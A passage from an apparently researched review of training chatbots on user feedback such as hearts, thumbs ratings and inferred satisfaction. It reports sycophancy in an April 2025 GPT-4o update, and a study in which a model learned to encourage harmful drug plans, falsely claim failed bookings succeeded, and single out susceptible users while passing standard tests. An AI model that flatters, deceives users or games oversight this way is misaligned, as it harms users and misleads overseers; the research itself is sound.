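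| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

Without the correction, both KTO and BCO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all five tasks. On headlines and titles, they even did worse than the unpersonalised model they started from. The correction made the other people's texts useful, but word overlap doesn't measure whether users would have liked the results. The method also needs access to other people's writing, which Ma and colleagues recognise as a privacy risk.

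### Ratings inferred from replies

Users who never press a rating button may still show what they think of an answer in their next message. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to infer ratings from these messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

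To find more approval, they also counted a follow-up that engages with the answer as mildly positive. This gave four levels:

1. The user explicitly rejects the answer.
2. The user points out an error.
3. The user engages with the answer.
4. The user expresses satisfaction.

Peng and colleagues then reclassified about 12,000 unclear cases as positive because the user had approved of a closely related answer within two turns. They dropped the remaining unclear cases, which left 186,000 examples. They report little noise in a check of 100 examples, but the levels are a language model's guesses about satisfaction, not ratings chosen by users. Level 3 is particularly uncertain, because people also ask follow-up questions when an answer confuses them.

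Their reward model learns by ordinal regression, a method for levels that have an order but no fixed spacing. For each answer it estimates three probabilities, that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for these three yes-or-no questions, and the final score is

R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The loss is then 0.7 if the inferred level was 3, 1.1 if it was 2 and 3.3 if it was 1, so the loss grows with the size of the error. Training doesn't depend on the levels being equally far apart, but the final score does, since each step up adds at most one point.

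The larger of two versions, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0 on RewardBench, below the 93.7 of the best HelpSteer2 model described earlier. It picked correct answers over more attractively presented ones 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight reward models trained on comparisons. Peng and colleagues also used it to choose training examples for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they chose the examples with a reward model trained on comparisons. Reward models trained on the same number of examples did better when the examples came from ten times as many users.

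People often complain when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, even if the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such ratings, about 0.3% of the data, before training. On tests where refusing was right, the smaller reward model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. With the corrections, however, its accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrections seem to have made the model score refusals higher in general.

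### Training on hearts

The best evidence from live users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users can attach to answers. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of answers. The researchers chose the heart over the thumbs-up because it was slightly more strongly associated with people still using the chatbot a week or two later.

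A reward model learned to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart from a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative rating, with a value of 0. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three learned from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

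| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is clear. The 9.7% gain is less certain (p = 0.034) because the test treats prompts as independent, though the same person may have sent many of them. The abstract's account of the results mentions the need to balance objectives, but the version with the larger gain became substantially less helpful by the reward model's standard. Safety scores also fell in both versions.

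Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Both models trained on hearts learned this pattern. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one that was trained with more weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Its tone also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it tended to give justified refusals low scores because users rarely give them hearts.

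### Why the user approved

When a user gives a heart to an answer that ends with a goodbye, they may have found the answer helpful, liked its kind tone or just wanted to end the conversation, and the rating doesn't record which. A reward model can only learn which features of an answer tend to accompany approval. Because a goodbye is easier to detect than good advice, the model may learn to reward goodbyes. A thumbs-down is also ambiguous, since the answer may have been false, too long, or true but unwelcome.

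Users often explain in a written reply why they liked or disliked an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses such replies without turning them into ratings. Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer, gets a sentence beginning with "yes" and complains. The same language model processes the conversation again with the complaint included and recalculates the probability of each word in its original answer. Each word's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The words after "yes" are less probable once the complaint is included, so training makes them rarer without penalizing "yes".

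Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 after training on 14,000 conversations. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. This approach solves the credit assignment problem within an answer, but it only works if the user writes back and the model can correctly interpret the complaint.

Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read, to predict which of two chatbot answers each worker preferred. Accuracy was 64% with these signals, compared with 55% for a reward model that used only the text. Such signals are plentiful, but they show attention more directly than approval, and they don't reveal why a person approves of an answer.

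### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company soon withdrew the update.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on sycophancy*, published within days, gives a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but the changes "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. The company believed that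 together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's account shows that it trained a widely used model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and later suspected that they had contributed to the model's sycophancy. Several things changed at once, so the account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The mechanism is also uncertain. Users may have rewarded flattery directly, or the new signals may have done harm mainly by diluting an older one that discouraged it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, attributes the sycophancy to overtraining on these ratings more firmly than OpenAI's wording supports. Meta's experiment is better evidence of cause, because only the weight on hearts differed between its models, but it measured cheerfulness and farewells rather than sycophancy.

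User ratings also failed as a safety check. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it after favourable trials with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users like being flattered, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In 2026, Chang and colleagues still named OpenAI as a provider that uses explicit user feedback, but the only study they cited for this was Han and colleagues' work at Meta.

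### Users who reward harmful answers

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far a model might go to win approval. They trained Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained model, in repeated rounds. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, then learned from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings through KTO.

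In one setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and approved of answers that gave it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see and disliked hearing about. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the harmful plans and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

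Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that most users were sensible and only a few rewarded encouragement. The model had some background on each user, and even when just 2% were susceptible, it learned to recognise them and encourage their plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This is the best strategy for collecting approval from a mixed group. It is also hard to detect. With 2% of users susceptible, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

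The first of the researchers' two main remedies was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the model did better on the standard tests, which could give its developers false confidence.

Before each round of training, they also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, remove conversations it judged harmful. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the drug setting, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

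The researchers designed the simulated users to approve of harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users would. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough to cause the problem, so it matters less whether the average simulated user is realistic. Real ratings could make the problem better or worse, because so few people press the buttons that raters may differ greatly from users as a whole. If susceptible people rate more often than others, 2% of users could supply far more than 2% of the ratings.
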